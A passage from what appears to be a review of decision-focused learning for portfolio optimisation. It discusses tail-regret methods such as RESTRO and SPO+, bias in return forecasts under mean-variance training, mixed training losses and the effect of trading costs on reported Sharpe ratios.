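On the standard data, training on average regret did as well as training on its tail. When the data contained traps, SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared-error training on routes and knapsacks, because it learned to favour options that were good on average. RESTRO corrected this and did better than squared-error training.

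RESTRO's gain was much smaller for portfolios, at 7% below SPO+ and 9% below squared error. This may be because each special asset in the portfolio problem turns bad independently, whereas all the special options in the route and knapsack problems turn bad at the same time. Real crashes hit many assets together, so this test may understate RESTRO's benefit for portfolios.

In another test, which used electricity prices to schedule ten tasks, RESTRO reduced tail regret by 1.3% compared with SPO+ on the original data, and by 4.6% with added traps. RESTRO took about as long to train as SPO+ on all these problems, and choosing a portfolio with it needs only one ordinary optimisation. The published results include only tail regret, so they do not show how much average regret RESTRO gave up. Mandi and colleagues did not compare it with Gen-DFL.

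### What happens to the return forecasts

Training on decisions can produce forecasts that no longer look like returns. *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studies an investor who maximises expected return minus λ times the variance. Without limits on the weights, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the forecasts is the forecast errors multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix and divided by 2λ.

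The inverse covariance makes some forecast errors matter far more than others. Suppose two shares have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The gradient is 19 times smaller if both forecasts are one point too high than if one is a point too high and the other a point too low, although the squared error is the same. In the second case, the investor buys one share and sells the other because of a difference that does not exist.

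Lee, Jeon and colleagues then trained forecasters on daily returns of the Dow 30 and S&P 100 shares from 2010 to 2024, with short selling excluded from the portfolios. Decision-focused training made return forecasts too high for the shares that the optimiser held and too low for those it left out. For the shares with the largest weights, the forecasts were too high by 0.5 to 1.5, which is 50% to 150% a day if returns are in fractions.

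They attribute this bias to the inverse covariance, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Without limits on the weights, regret is the squared forecast error weighted by the inverse covariance, so it is lowest when the forecasts are correct. The ban on short selling matters because lowering the forecast for a share that already has zero weight does not increase regret, and neither does raising the forecast for a share already at its maximum weight.

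Forecasts this extreme outweigh the optimiser's risk penalty. With a maximum weight of 20%, portfolios from decision-focused training held five stocks, the fewest the limit allows, at every λ from 0.1 to 5. With squared-error training, the average number rose from 6.1 to 7.5 as λ grew. A CVaR penalty in the optimiser would probably lose its influence in the same way, unless the training loss also accounted for tail losses.

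Mixing the two training losses worked better than either alone in many cases. The table shows the results at λ = 1.

| Weight on the decision loss | Dow 30, Sharpe ratio | Dow 30, maximum drawdown | S&P 100, Sharpe ratio | S&P 100, maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error only) | 0.52 | 24.2% | 0.54 | 24.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 22.1% | 0.75 | 26.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 21.8% | 1.26 | 21.4% |
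| 0.75 | 1.31 | 20.3% | 0.80 | 23.7% |
| 1 (decision loss only) | 0.76 | 25.6% | 0.95 | 28.7% |

The best mixture differs between the two groups of shares and changes with λ, so an investor could not have known it in advance. At λ = 5, training on squared error gave the smallest drawdown in both groups.

Forecasts trained under one set of portfolio constraints may also work poorly under another. When Lee, Jin and Lee trained forecasters with a ban on short selling and lifted it for the test, the forecaster trained on squared error held up best.

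### Trading costs

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization*, trained forecasters to maximise the Sharpe ratio of portfolios with a fixed number of holdings, using daily prices from four markets. Their optimiser, which picks the shares in three steps, achieved a higher Sharpe ratio with these forecasters than with ordinary forecasts in all 12 tests. The decision-focused version also beat the strongest other optimiser using ordinary forecasts in seven tests, including all six in the larger Korean and Japanese markets, but did worse in the other five. Jeon and colleagues allowed short selling and did not penalise turnover. They also excluded companies that entered or left an index during the period, which removes some of the worst losers.

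Trading costs could change such results, because daily forecasts can cause a lot of trading. At 0.1% of the amount traded, replacing one of five equal holdings every day costs about 10% a year, and replacing all five costs about 50%. In the table above, the best mixture on the Dow 30 earned 31.2% a year and squared-error training earned 11.5%. That advantage of 19.7 percentage points would remain after an extra 10% a year in costs, but not after an extra 50%.

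Lee, Jin and Lee included a trading cost of 0.1% of turnover in their test on S&P 100 shares. They forecast returns 21 trading days ahead, and every 21 days the optimiser chose new weights by balancing expected return against variance. At that pace, even replacing the whole portfolio each time would cost about 2.4% a year.

| Training | Annual return | Sharpe ratio (standard deviation over five runs) | Maximum drawdown |
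|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 37.5% | 0.92 (0.14) | 40.0% |
| OptNet's solver | 47.9% | 1.15 (0.63) | 34.9% |
| CvxpyLayers | 47.4% | 1.15 (0.52) | 36.5% |
| PEAR | 58.8% | 1.44 (0.47) | 29.4% |

All three decision-focused methods still outperformed training on squared error after costs. PEAR's Sharpe ratio was higher than that of squared error by about 2.4 standard errors across training runs, while the other two methods were ahead by less than one. All three differentiate the same optimality conditions, so they should produce similar portfolios, and PEAR's lead over the other two may be partly luck. The published returns imply a test period of about two years, over which the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 0.7.

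These portfolios penalise variance, and drawdown is the test's only measure of extreme losses. Gen-DFL and RESTRO have no comparable result for CVaR because their portfolio experiments used simulated returns and left out trading costs.
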